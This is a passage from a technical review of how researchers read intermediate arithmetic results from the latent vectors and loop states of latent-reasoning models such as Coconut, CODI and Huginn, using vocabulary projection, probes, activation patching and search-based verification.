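The removal and averaging experiments do not show whether Coconut's vectors on ProsQA are unused or redundant, but in either case studying them is unlikely to reveal the reasoning behind the answer. Arithmetic is more promising because the models trained separately for it do depend on their vectors, and activation patching confirms that some individual vectors affect the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore used only GSM8k-Aug when they later examined what the vectors contain.

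## Finding intermediate results inside latent vectors

CODI and Coconut depend on their latent vectors for arithmetic, so those vectors might contain intermediate results, such as 180, 60 and 240 in the employee problem. Researchers mostly look for such numbers in three ways. Vocabulary projection lists the words that a hidden state most closely matches. Linear probing tests whether a simple classifier can recover a chosen value from the state. Activation patching tests whether replacing the state changes the answer.

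### Vocabulary projection

Vocabulary projection works on a hidden state $h_t^{(l)}$ from any layer $l$ and position $t$, not only on those at the top of the stack:

$$\tilde{p}_t^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\big(W\, \text{N}(h_t^{(l)})\big)$$

Here N is the normalisation step the model applies before its output layer. The researcher then looks up the probability or rank of a number such as 60. The method needs no training, so it can't learn to solve the problem by itself.

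A high probability for 60 doesn't show that the model calculated 60 or will use it. A low probability is even weaker evidence that 60 is absent, because the output layer only picks up what helps to choose the next word, and the model may store 60 in directions that this layer ignores. If the model splits a long number into two tokens, a single projection can show only one of them.

### Linear probes and why they need a control

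A researcher trains a linear probe to recover one property from hidden states. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, use the simplest kind, which multiplies the state by a trained matrix $A$ and picks the value with the highest score:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_k \,(A h)_k$$

Each hidden state has 256 numbers and the property has 50 possible values, so $A$ has 50 rows and 256 columns. The probe is tested on examples that weren't used to train it, where random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

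Training makes a probe more sensitive than vocabulary projection, but a probe can also score well without using any information from the state. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026), one probe recovered a digit from the question 40.8% of the time. Always guessing the most common digit would have done as well, because that digit made up 40.8% of the examples.

A control task catches this. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, train another probe on the same states after shuffling the labels, and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's:

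$$S = \text{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{shuffled}}$$

They call $S$ the probe's selectivity. A probe trained on shuffled labels can still learn which digit is most common, so in the example above it would also score about 40%, and the selectivity would be close to zero.

Shuffling doesn't show whether the model or the probe did the calculation. If a hidden state contains copies of 600 and 10%, a probe may learn to predict 60 from them even if the model never multiplied them. Shalev Merin therefore trains a comparison probe on the inputs alone and counts only accuracy above that probe's. The extra accuracy may still come from a general mixture of the inputs, in which $a+b$ and $a-b$ are equally easy to read. To rule this out, Shalev Merin changes the plus in the question to a minus and checks whether the readable value changes from the sum to the difference.

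Probes can also miss information that is present in the hidden states, so a failed probe is poor evidence that a model hasn't computed something. Shalev Merin made ten copies of a question that differ only in the last digit of one number, so any difference between their hidden states has to come from that digit. In Ouro-1.4B, a looped model, a probe trained on those differences recovered the digit 92–97% of the time at the last position before the answer. An ordinary probe recovered it only 15–23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, because other information about the question obscured the digit.

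A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the value. Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, for the capital of the country that contains a given city. At the last word of the prompt, a probe could identify the country 92–100% of the time from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the entire hidden state there didn't change the answer. The model had used the country at an earlier position. Darade and Thorat found something similar in a transformer that solves an arithmetic task with 99.83% accuracy (*Represented Is Not Computed*, 2026). Probes could read the intermediate values of the obvious solution, but those values weren't carried by the route to the output that the researchers located.

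### Activation patching

Activation patching intervenes in the computation. Liang and Pan first run the model on a problem it solves correctly and save its hidden states. They then change one input number and run it again. During this corrupted run, they overwrite a single hidden state with the saved one:

$$h_t^{(l)}(\tilde{x}) \leftarrow h_t^{(l)}(x)$$

where $x$ is the original problem and $\tilde{x}$ the corrupted one. If the model then returns to the original answer, that state carried information it needed. The measure of recovery is

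$$\text{Lift} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{patched}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For example, if accuracy is 100% on the original problems, 10% on the corrupted ones and 82% after patching, the lift is 0.8.

A high lift shows that the state matters, but a hidden state holds many things, and any of them may cause the effect. Shalev Merin tried to replace only the part of the state that encodes an intermediate result, which changed the answer in 28–35% of cases. However, that part overlapped with a copied input digit, and excluding the overlap reduced the figure to 1–3%. This correction can go too far, since the corrected test detected the value in only three of five small transformers that certainly used it.

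A lift of zero is also ambiguous, because the model may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

### Two intermediate results in a CODI model

In December 2025, the researchers who devised the three-mode comparison applied these tools to a CODI model built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama. They wrote 20 problem templates and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more. Each current member then recruits 2 additional people. The solution takes three steps:

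$$3 + 5 = 8, \qquad 8 \times 2 = 16, \qquad 8 + 16 = 24$$

Vocabulary projection showed 8 in the third latent vector and 16 in the fifth. The final answer, 24, didn't appear in any of the vectors, as expected, because CODI's written training solutions leave out the last step. The pattern held across 1,000 problems. Both intermediate results had high probability even when the model gave a wrong answer. Most of the other words in the projection had very low probability and made little sense.

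The patching experiments are more convincing. The researchers replaced a latent vector with an average of vectors from other problems. Accuracy didn't change when those problems had the same intermediate result. When they had a different one, accuracy fell notably, but only when the third or fifth vector was replaced. Both kinds of replacement came from other problems, so unfamiliar input alone can't explain the drop.

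They also tried to steer the model to a specific wrong answer through the fifth vector. In the team problem, replacing 16 with 18 should change the answer to $8 + 18 = 26$. The model gave the intended answer much more often than after a random replacement, but still not very often, probably because the prompt still contained 3, 5 and 2, and the model could work out part of the solution directly from these numbers.

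To block that route, the researchers averaged the hidden states of the prompt over 50 versions of each template, which blurred the numbers but kept the structure of the problem. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring its original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate results worked just as well, while vectors from problems with different results didn't help.

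So the useful content of the vectors seems to be mainly those two numbers, 8 and 16. But the vectors alone recover only about a third of the model's normal accuracy, even though 8 and 16 are enough to get 24. The rest of the accuracy depends on the prompt, and someone who reads only the vectors would miss what the prompt contributes.

### What a tuned lens added

Plain projection assumes that a middle layer stores information in the same form as the last one. A tuned lens drops this assumption by training a small correction for each layer $l$, a matrix $B_l$ and a vector $c_l$, so that the projection matches the model's final output more closely:

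$$\tilde{p}_t^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\big(W\, \text{N}(B_l h_t^{(l)} + c_l)\big)$$

A later experiment trained such a lens on 500 arithmetic problems and applied it to the same CODI model and team problem. The lens showed the number 10 in the first, third and fifth vectors, which the experimenter took to mean that the vectors contain the final answer after all.

But the answer to the problem is 24. Adding two people once, instead of two for each member, gives $3 + 5 + 2 = 10$. Unless the model answered 10, the lens didn't find the final answer. If it did, the result would be interesting, because the vectors would contain the outcome of a wrong shortcut next to the correct intermediate results. Patching could show which of the two numbers the model relies on, but the experiment didn't include it.

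The other results are hard to reconcile. Across many problems, the lens detected the final answer most often in the even-numbered vectors, although in the example it appeared in the odd-numbered ones. Part of this discrepancy may come from numbering, since the third vector is number 2 if counting starts at zero. Lenses trained on the latent vectors did worse than the one trained on ordinary text. One of them, trained only on odd-numbered vectors, produced numbers almost everywhere, even before the latent reasoning had started, so a trained lens can evidently add content of its own, as a probe can.

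The follow-up reasonably cautions that plain projection may miss information, but it doesn't overturn the finding about 8 and 16, because the evidence for that finding comes from patching.

### Longer calculations leave fewer traces

The team problem has only two intermediate results. Liang and Pan wanted to know what happens as the chain gets longer, so they trained small CODI models, with three layers and six latent vectors, on a task of adjustable length. The model receives numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and updates a running value $s$:

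$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\, x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

"Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. If the inputs are 6, 9 and 4, then $s_2 = 6 \times 9 + 1 = 55$, which leaves 5, and $s_3 = 5 \times 4 + 1 = 21$. The answer is 21, and 5 is the only intermediate result.

With two updates, vocabulary projection finds the intermediate result $s_2$ in all six latent vectors, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, and probes recover it almost perfectly. The last input never enters these vectors. The model copies it directly from the question to the answer position and combines it with $s_2$ there.

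Liang and Pan then examined which vectors carry $s_2$ to the answer. In one experiment, they replaced the hidden state at a given position with the one from a problem that had the same last input but a different $s_2$, and counted how often the model switched to that problem's answer. In another, they stopped the answer position from attending to any latent reasoning position except one.

| Position | Switches to the other problem's answer | Accuracy when only this position is available |
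|---|---|---|
| Marker before the vectors | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Vector 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Vector 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Vector 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Vector 6 | 0% | 28% |

Liang and Pan conclude that the early vectors do the computation and that the later ones are no longer the main route to the answer. This is probably right, but the swap exaggerates the contrast. Each vector feeds into the next, so a swap at the beginning changes every later vector, while a swap at the end leaves several intact copies of the original $s_2$ that the model can use to answer. When vector 6 is the only one available, the model can still use it some of the time. The marker shows the opposite pattern. It determines which $s_2$ the vectors receive, but the model can't read the value directly from it when answering.

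With three updates, both intermediate results usually appear, although in some training runs only the later one does. With four or more, only the last intermediate result is reliably readable, sometimes along with the one before it. In problems with five updates, for example, $s_4$ appears in the early vectors and $s_5$ towards the end, but there is no sign of $s_2$ or $s_3$. The same pattern holds for problems with 31 updates. Liang and Pan tried between 1 and 20 latent vectors and found that adding more did not produce a longer chain of intermediate results.

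They attribute this to how much earlier information the task lets a model discard. For example, if the modulus is 50 and the next input is 10, running values of 3 and 8 both become 31, since $3 \times 10 + 1 = 31$ and $8 \times 10 + 1 = 81$, which leaves 31 after subtracting 50. The difference between the two values then has no effect on later steps. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 merge values in this way, so a model can often solve the task by summarizing the early steps roughly and computing only the last few exactly. If the modulus is prime, no input merges values, and the model has to keep track of everything.

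The accuracy figures fit this account fairly well. They average over problems with up to 32 inputs.

| Modulus | Written steps | CODI | Answer at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 47 (prime) | 90.9% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| 46 | 93.6% | 16.7% | 5.9% |
| 49 | 100% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 44.0% | 25.8% |
| 48 | 100% | 91.1% | 45.6% |

The table looks more like a continuum than the split between prime and non-prime moduli that Liang and Pan describe. CODI does badly on both 46 and 49, though neither is prime. At 49, only one input in eight merges any values, and at 46, nearly all the inputs that merge values do so only in pairs. At 48, two thirds of the inputs merge values and some leave only two possibilities, so there is much less to store.

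With prime moduli, even the last intermediate result disappears from the vectors, and with a modulus of 41 this happens with just two updates. So four updates isn't a general limit on latent reasoning. Liang and Pan confirmed this with a task that replaces multiplication with lookup tables, so they could choose how many operations merge values. With five updates, all the steps appeared in the vectors if every operation merged values, only the late ones if some did, and none if no operation did.

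It remains unclear how the model reaches the last intermediate result when the earlier ones can't be found in its latent vectors. It may compute a summary that doesn't correspond to any step a person would write, or it may store the steps in a form that neither projection nor probes can read. Either way, these methods can't reveal a mistake in an early step.

### Decoding Huginn loop by loop

If Huginn's loops through its four shared layers work like a chain of thought, an intermediate result should appear in an early loop and the answer in a later one. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* looked for this in short problems such as $2 \times 3 + 1$, where 6 should appear before 7. The model ran 16 loops per word and had to answer without writing out any steps.

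Huginn's design offers two ways to project a state onto the vocabulary. The plain projection sends it directly to the output layer. The coda lens first sends it through the coda $C$, the two layers that normally follow the last loop:

$$z_{\text{plain}} = W\, \text{N}(s), \qquad z_{\text{coda}} = W\, \text{N}\big(C(\text{N}(s))\big)$$

The softmax of $z$ gives the word probabilities. The two lenses give opposite results for the same states. In one example, the plain projection of the fourth layer's output produced "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens produced the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. At the first layer, the plain projection produced mostly digits, and the coda lens produced words like "answer" and "clarification". Anyone who followed one lens through all the layers would see numbers appear and vanish in every loop, and might mistake this for reasoning.

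The disagreement makes sense because the layers have different roles. In normal use, the coda receives only the fourth layer's output, so it was never trained to read the output of the other three. The fourth layer also has to prepare the state for the next loop, which *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* suggests may make its output unusual. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that in Huginn and two of the other three looped models it studied, each layer settles into its own stable state over the loops and keeps doing the same job in each one. Neighbouring layers can therefore hold quite different kinds of information, so it makes more sense to compare the same layer across loops.

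*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* did this, using the third layer for the plain projection and the fourth for the coda lens. It selected 67 problems that Huginn had solved and in which every result was a single digit. The intermediate result and the final answer both climbed quickly in the early loops, with the final answer ahead. Around the sixth loop, the intermediate result overtook the final answer in most problems. This might mean that the model revises its answer using the intermediate result, though nobody has tested this.

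This experiment also used a weak comparison. To judge whether 6 ranked high, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* compared it with the word "the". But a model that predicts only that the answer is a digit will rank every digit above "the", so a digit unrelated to the problem would have been a better control.

The accuracy results also show no evidence of a hidden chain of reasoning. Increasing the number of loops from four to 32 raised Huginn's GSM8k score only from 3.1% to 4.9%, compared with 24.9% under strict scoring when it wrote out its steps. But the paper says its tools could have missed a subtler form of reasoning, and it suggests activation patching as the next step.

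### Newer looped models

Sesodia and colleagues found a much clearer chain in small models they trained themselves. In their task, the model is given a circle of 16 numbered points as a list, in random order, of which point follows which. It has to output the point reached after a given number of hops from a starting point. Four hops from 3, for example, might lead through 11, 6 and 2 to 9. The training loss has no term for the points along the way.

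In a model with four layers and eight loops, probes could read the successive points at about one hop per loop. Models with fewer loops than hops took several hops in one loop. In an ordinary 32-layer model that solved the same task, probes found nothing beyond the starting point in the first 25 layers, then found all the remaining points within a few layers of each other.

To test whether the looped model uses these states, Sesodia and colleagues replaced them with states from a walk around the same circle from a different starting point. Two of three models then always finished the other walk when the swap came after the second loop, and the third did so when it came after the sixth. This proves that the states affect the output, but it is weaker evidence about the intermediate points, because a state that recorded only the other starting point could have the same effect. In a stricter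 test, the replacement state came from a different circle, so the model had to continue along its own route from the point in that state. Only one of five models did this.

Sesodia and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why Huginn looked so different. The first is that *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* used no probes. In Sesodia and colleagues' own models, probes worked in most training runs, while vocabulary projection tracked every hop in only one run for each number of loops. The second is that Huginn was trained with a random number of loops, so it could never depend on a particular loop to do a particular step.

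Their result also casts some doubt on a claim in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026). According to that paper, one can read the end of any loop without approximation because every loop ends at the same place in the network as the final loop. The loops do all end there, but an output layer trained only on the final loop may not work well on earlier ones.

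Olszowiec and colleagues measured how early the words in an answer settle in eight looped models, counting a word as settled once the most probable choice no longer changes. In six of the models, 76–89% of words were settled after the first loop. In Huginn, only 33% were, and it took 8 to 11 loops to reach 90%. These averages don't rule out reasoning in the loops, because many words in an answer are easy to predict and the few that require calculation hardly affect the total.

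The most careful arithmetic test of a newer model is Shalev Merin's study of Ouro-1.4B. In problems that first combine $a$ and $b$ and then bring in $c$, the hidden state just before the last digit of the answer contained a faint trace of the intermediate result, which changed with the operation in the question as it should. But the trace made up less than 1% of what remained after accounting for the inputs and the answer, and it could equally have been the answer with $c$ added back. Replacing it changed the digit in 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) cites this as a value that the model doesn't use, but Shalev Merin leaves open whether the model uses it.

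A looped model may also reason correctly even when its intermediate results are hard to read. In *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), looped models solved longer problems than they saw in training. Many of the expected intermediate values were hard to find with vocabulary projection, especially in the early loops, even when the final answer was right.

### How far these findings reach

Patching has tied specific intermediate results to the answer only in small models. The CODI model for word problems has about 1 billion parameters, the models for the polynomial task have three layers, and those of Sesodia and colleagues have at most 26 million parameters. The tasks are also limited to arithmetic or following links, because researchers using these methods need to know in advance which value to look for. In a legal argument or a plan with several defensible routes, it isn't obvious what the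 equivalent of 8 and 16 would be.

CODI also learns from written solutions, which may be why its vectors hold the numbers a person would write down. Liang and Pan tested this on long problems by removing parts of the training. When they removed the loss that aligns the latent mode with the written one, the last intermediate result still appeared in the vectors. When they also stopped training the model to write its steps, that result disappeared. A model that learned latent reasoning from rewards for correct answers, with no written examples, might therefore be much harder to read.

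Models may not need written solutions to develop readable intermediate steps, though. Sesodia and colleagues trained looped models without worked examples, and the models still developed such steps. But the training included walks of every length, so each intermediate point was also the answer to a shorter problem. Few real tasks come with an easier version for every intermediate step.

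## Checking whether a latent step is correct

Once researchers can read an intermediate result from a latent vector, they can check whether it is correct. Most evaluations of latent models grade only the final answer, which can hide mistakes in the intermediate steps.

One GSM8k-Aug problem is about Carmen, who needs 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, and the question is how long she spent on them. The gold trace has three steps:

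$$10 \times 3 = 30, \qquad 5 \times 8 = 40, \qquad 30 + 40 = 70$$

If the correct products are 30 and 40, a model that computes both as 35 still gets the right sum, 70. Grading only the final answer gives this model full marks because its two errors cancel. A model that computes both products correctly but adds them up to 80 gets no marks, although two of its three steps were correct.

### Written steps as a standard of comparison

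A reader can grade written steps one at a time. For example, the line "10 × 3 = 35" is wrong whatever the final answer is. Developers automate this grading with process reward models, which score each written step. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing process reward models can't score latent vectors, because the vectors have no linguistic form.

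Grading a written step shows only whether the text is correct, and the model's answer may not depend on that text. In the 2025 swapping experiment by Zhang, Tang and colleagues, LLaMA 3 8B kept its original answer 47% of the time when it received another question's written steps. If it had always followed those steps, it would have given the same answer by coincidence about 25% of the time.

A latent step has the same problem, and evaluators must also work out what the step is before they can grade it.

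### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a backtracking search that checks whether a model's latent vectors contain a complete gold trace. For each vector, they list the ten words that vocabulary projection ranks highest. In Carmen's problem, the search first checks that 70 is among the top ten words at the position where the model gives its answer. It then looks for 30 and 40 in the latent vectors, for 10 and 3 at positions before 30, and for 5 and 8 at positions before 40. The trace counts as found only if every number appears before the result that depends on it. The search ignores plus and times signs because the models rarely encode them in a form that projection can read.

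Coconut with GPT-2 passes this test on Carmen's problem. The first latent state has 3 and 10 among its top three words, and the second has 30 at the top. The fourth has 5 and 8, the fifth has 40, and the last has 70.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the search on 1,194 test problems. When the search had to find every number of the dataset's own solution in the vectors, it succeeded on 54% of the problems that Coconut with GPT-2 answered correctly. Many problems have more than one valid solution, and accepting alternatives from a second dataset raised the figure to 65%. Letting the search take operands from the question raised it to 93%.

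Allowing numbers from the question is reasonable, since a model can look up 10 and 3 there without copying them into a vector. But it makes the test much easier. In Carmen's problem, the search has to find only 30 and 40. A correctly answered one-step problem should pass automatically, because its operands are in the question and its result is the answer.

The results for the other three models depend heavily on this allowance. For Coconut with Llama and both CODI models, the search found a trace in 65 to 71% of correctly answered problems when it could use numbers from the question, and in only 8 to 17% when it could not. These models mostly store results and leave out the operands. The abstract of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's conference version gives the range for all four models as 71 to 93%, instead of 65 to 93%.

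### How much the search proves

Ten words at each of several positions could contain many numbers by chance. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched instead for five solutions from other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five in only 2 to 8% of cases.

This control may be weaker than it looks, because the search begins with the final answer and a solution borrowed from another problem usually ends in a different number. If Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the same rule to the borrowed solutions, most of those solutions would have failed before the search reached the latent vectors. A stricter control would keep the answer and change the steps, for example by searching for 25 and 45 in Carmen's problem instead of 30 and 40.

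On problems that the models got wrong, the search still found a correct solution 24 to 36% of the time. The rule about the final answer also affects this figure, because the correct answer was among the top ten words in only 46.5 to 56% of the wrong predictions. The search therefore failed immediately on about half of them, whatever their vectors contained, so the gap between right and wrong answers is partly a product of the method.

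One of the wrong answers shows what step-by-step grading can add. Bailey starts with an unknown amount of money, receives 5 dollars a week for 8 weeks and ends up with 100 dollars. The correct steps are $5 \times 8 = 40$ and $100 - 40 = 60$. Coconut answered 140. The top-ranked word for one of its vectors was 40, and 60 was among the top ten words for the answer, so the search counted the correct solution as found. But 140 ranked higher than 60, probably because the model added the 40 instead of subtracting it. Coconut made its mistake in the last step, after getting the first one right. The example also shows that a model can encode a correct solution without following it.

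The search can fail on sound reasoning as well. In a problem about crabs, the gold trace computes $36 + 40 = 76$ and then $76 + 46 = 122$. Coconut seems to have added all three numbers at once, so 76 never appeared and the search failed. In another problem, the gold trace writes 30% as 30/100, while the model seems to store just 30. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude from such cases that their figures are a lower bound on how readable the models are. But the search can also accept solutions that the model didn't use, so the figures aren't necessarily a lower bound.

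Longer solutions are harder to find. On correctly answered problems, the search's success rate with GPT-2 fell from 99% for two steps to 38% for five with Coconut, and from 85% to 20% with CODI. Some decline is inevitable because there are more numbers to find. But if the search had an 85% chance of finding each intermediate result, it would find all four in a five-step problem about 52% of the time, not 20%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the decline to the models' limited capacity for longer traces. This fits Coconut's training, which used two vectors for each written step and six in total, enough for only three steps.

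### Testing a step without a known solution

Backtracking needs a gold trace, which is least useful when the model has done something unexpected. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method, forward chaining, which proposes a step and tests it by changing the question. If a vector in Carmen's problem contains 30 because the model multiplied 10 by 3, changing the 3 crosswords in the question to 2 should change the 30 to 20.

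The method takes the highest-ranked whole number in each latent state as the result of a possible step. It then lists the ways to produce that number with basic arithmetic, using numbers from the question, earlier results or a nearby earlier state. For each candidate calculation, it makes three changed versions of the question and checks whether the decoded number changes as predicted. Finally, it works backwards from the model's answer to link the steps into a full solution.

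Dilgren and Wiegreffe illustrate this with a CODI model based on Llama and a word problem. Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. The problem asks how many medals were given out. The correct steps are $22 - 5 = 17$, $22 + 17 = 39$ and $39 \times 10 = 390$. The third latent state has 17 as its top number. The method finds two ways to get 17, $22 - 5$ and $5 + 22 - 10$, and uses the changed questions to tell them apart.

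| Change to the question | $5 + 22 - 10$ predicts | $22 - 5$ predicts | Number decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

Only $22 - 5$ fits all four results. The first two changes don't distinguish between the candidates, so it matters which numbers the method changes.

The changed questions also show where the model goes wrong. When Izzy has 6 fewer medals, the correct results are 16, 38 and 380. The vectors show 16, then 40 with 38 ranked second, and the model answers 400. When Ali has 21 medals, the vectors correctly show 16 and 37, but the model answers 367 instead of 370. The addition went wrong in the first case and the multiplication in the second, which checking only the final answers would not have revealed.

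The vectors don't follow the written solution exactly, though. In the original problem, 39 is already the top number in the second state, before 17 appears. The model may get an early estimate directly from the question, for example as $22 + 22 - 5$.

### How often forward chaining works

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested the method on 460 GSM8k-Aug problems. They chose problems in which no number repeats and every number is a single token, because the method has to know which number to change and projection can't show a number split across tokens. For correct answers by Coconut with GPT-2, the share of problems with a fully verified solution depended on how many of the three tests each step had to pass:

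| Tests each step must pass | Problems with a verified solution |
|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 93% |
| 2 of 3 | 84% |
| 3 of 3 | 67% |

The 93% is too generous. In the medals problem, the loosest rule would count the wrong candidate $5 + 22 - 10$ as verified because it passed one of its three tests. The 67% may be too strict, because a model can miscalculate or switch methods when the question changes, even if the proposed step was right for the original.

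The share was up to 62 percentage points lower when Coconut with GPT-2 answered incorrectly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps in these cases and is then more likely to miscalculate. A missing solution could therefore serve as a warning that the answer is wrong, even without an answer key.

A larger base model made Coconut much harder to read. Moving from GPT-2 to the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lowered Coconut's share of verified solutions by up to 49 percentage points, while CODI's changed by at most 8. This fits the early-stopping results, in which Coconut with Llama made little use of its vectors on arithmetic. If most of the calculation happens before or outside the vectors, they will contain few steps to verify.

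Forward chaining can verify that a model took a step without showing that the step is correct. For example, it could confirm that a model computed $100 + 40$ in Bailey's problem, but someone would still have to notice that the problem requires subtraction. The method also assumes that the model's arithmetic is right. If a model wrongly computed $10 \times 3$ as 35, forward chaining would search for a valid way to make 35 and could propose $10 \times 3 + 5$. Further tests might reject this, but the method can't represent the mistake itself.

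Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that neither backtracking nor forward chaining proves that the model uses the steps these methods find. Backtracking only observes the vectors. Forward chaining changes the question, so it shows that a number in the vector depends on the question, but not whether the answer depends on that number. Activation patching can test whether it does. It would make sense to use forward chaining to propose a solution and patching to confirm each step.

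Forward chaining also needs tasks with a small set of known operations, where each step has one definite result. It doesn't suit logic problems in which every result is "true" or "false", because the steps would be impossible to tell apart.

### Training a classifier to score latent states

Another approach trains a classifier to score the hidden states without decoding them. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, did this for Huginn. They ran the model several times on each problem with different random starting states, which can lead to different answers. They then trained the classifier to predict from the states of all 32 loops whether the answer was correct.

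Du and colleagues acknowledge that latent states "may not have an intrinsic notion of 'correctness' themselves", so they define a run as correct if it leads to a correct answer. Under this definition, the two 35s in Carmen's problem count as correct reasoning.

They then used the classifier to choose between runs. The method samples 20 runs, picks one at random and accepts it with probability

$$\phi_i = \exp\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

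where $r_i$ is the run's score, $r_{\max}$ is the best score among the 20, and $\beta$ controls how strict the choice is. With $\beta = 0.1$, a run that scores 0.1 below the best has a 37% chance of acceptance. If the method rejects a run, it picks again. Du and colleagues avoid simply taking the highest score because the classifier makes mistakes, and the top-scoring run may be one of them.

The table shows Huginn's accuracy with and without this selection, and the classifier's AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct run scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. SVAMP is another set of grade-school word problems, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and MBPP tests Python programming.

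| Test set | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, selected run | AUC, first 10 tokens | AUC, last 10 tokens | AUC, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 32.6% | 38.5% | 0.742 | 0.863 | 0.884 |
| SVAMP | 51.7% | 53.8% | 0.980 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| CommonsenseQA | 50.0% | 51.7% | 0.595 | 0.644 | 0.671 |
| MBPP | 27.8% | 29.9% | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.807 |

The classifier detects something useful. On GSM8k, selecting by the model's own confidence reached only 34.2%, and majority vote reached 33.3%.

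### Do these scores grade the steps?

Much of the classifier's AUC of 0.987 on SVAMP may come from recognizing which problems Huginn can solve, rather than from telling right and wrong attempts at the same problem apart. In a separate test with 16 loops, Huginn's sampled answers were all wrong on 427 of the 1,000 problems and all right on 437. Only 136 problems had both right and wrong answers.

However, Du and colleagues' method must also have been good at choosing between attempts. With 16 loops, a perfect selector could have reached 57.3% by succeeding on all 437 easy problems and all 136 mixed ones. The method reached 56.0%, compared with 50.3% for a single run. This doesn't show that it checks the steps, since it could choose well just by recognizing when the model is heading for a right answer.

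The classifier may not be evaluating purely latent reasoning. It averages the hidden states over all the tokens in Huginn's output, and those tokens presumably include written steps, since Huginn's 32.6% on GSM8k is far above the 4.9% that *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* measured when the model had to answer without them. The classifier's AUC on GSM8k was also higher with the last ten tokens than with the first ten, as one would expect if it were partly detecting the model's confidence in a nearly finished answer.

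A classifier trained on CommonsenseQA improved Huginn's results on mathematics, although questions about everyday knowledge can't teach a classifier to check multiplication. Du and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned patterns of thinking common to both subjects, but a general signal of confidence would also explain the result. The method also worked on ordinary language models when Du and colleagues treated the layers as reasoning steps, so the signal is evidently not specific to models that loop. On GSM8k, the AUC for Llama-2-7B was 0.858, close to Huginn's 0.884.

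Decoding Huginn's states can suggest what went wrong in a particular run, whereas a low score from the classifier suggests only that the answer is wrong. Du and colleagues used the coda lens on short problems with 64 loops. For $(3 \times 2) + 1$, the top digit was 6 at loops 32 and 48 and the correct 7 at loop 64. For $(8 - 2) + 2$, it was 6 at all three points, as if the model had done the subtraction but had not finished the addition. These are only single examples.

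### Scoring each vector by where it leads

You and colleagues get closer to grading individual steps. Their model, LatentRM, gives each latent vector a score, which requires a training label for each vector. To get one, they stop after that vector and let the model finish the problem $M$ times with some randomness added. The label is the share of these attempts that reach the correct answer $a^*$:

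$$\tilde{y} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\{a_m = a^*\}$$

Here $a_m$ is the answer from attempt $m$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If six of eight answers are correct, the label is 0.75.

The randomness has to be added because a latent model has no word probabilities to sample from while it reasons. You et al. either switch off a random part of the network at each step or add random noise to the vectors.

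These labels work better than labels based on a single final answer. With eight attempts per problem, choosing the attempt that LatentRM scored highest gave 35.4% accuracy on GSM8k. Labelling every vector by the final answer of its own run gave only 30.7%, below the 33.6% of a majority vote.

Repeated attempts also make it less likely that a wrong step gets a high label because a later error cancels it. Suppose a vector in Carmen's problem contains 35 instead of 30. Most attempts that continue from this vector should compute $5 \times 8$ correctly and answer 75, so the vector gets a low label even if one attempt makes a second error and reaches the correct answer, 70.

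But the label measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a vector, which can differ from whether the vector is correct. A correct first step gets a low label if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model, and a useless vector gets a high label if the model can answer without it. Coconut solves almost all ProsQA problems with no latent vectors, so nearly any vector would get a high label there. LatentRM's scores are good for choosing between attempts, but they can't show that a particular step was right.

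More recent methods are also limited by rewards that depend only on answers. During training, *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) fixes the latent reasoning, samples several answers from that point and averages their rewards. This reduces noise, because the reward for a single answer depends on luck as well as the quality of the reasoning. If a piece of reasoning leads to the right answer 60% of the time, a single answer gives a reward of either 0 or 1, while an average over eight answers is typically within about 0.17 of 0.6.

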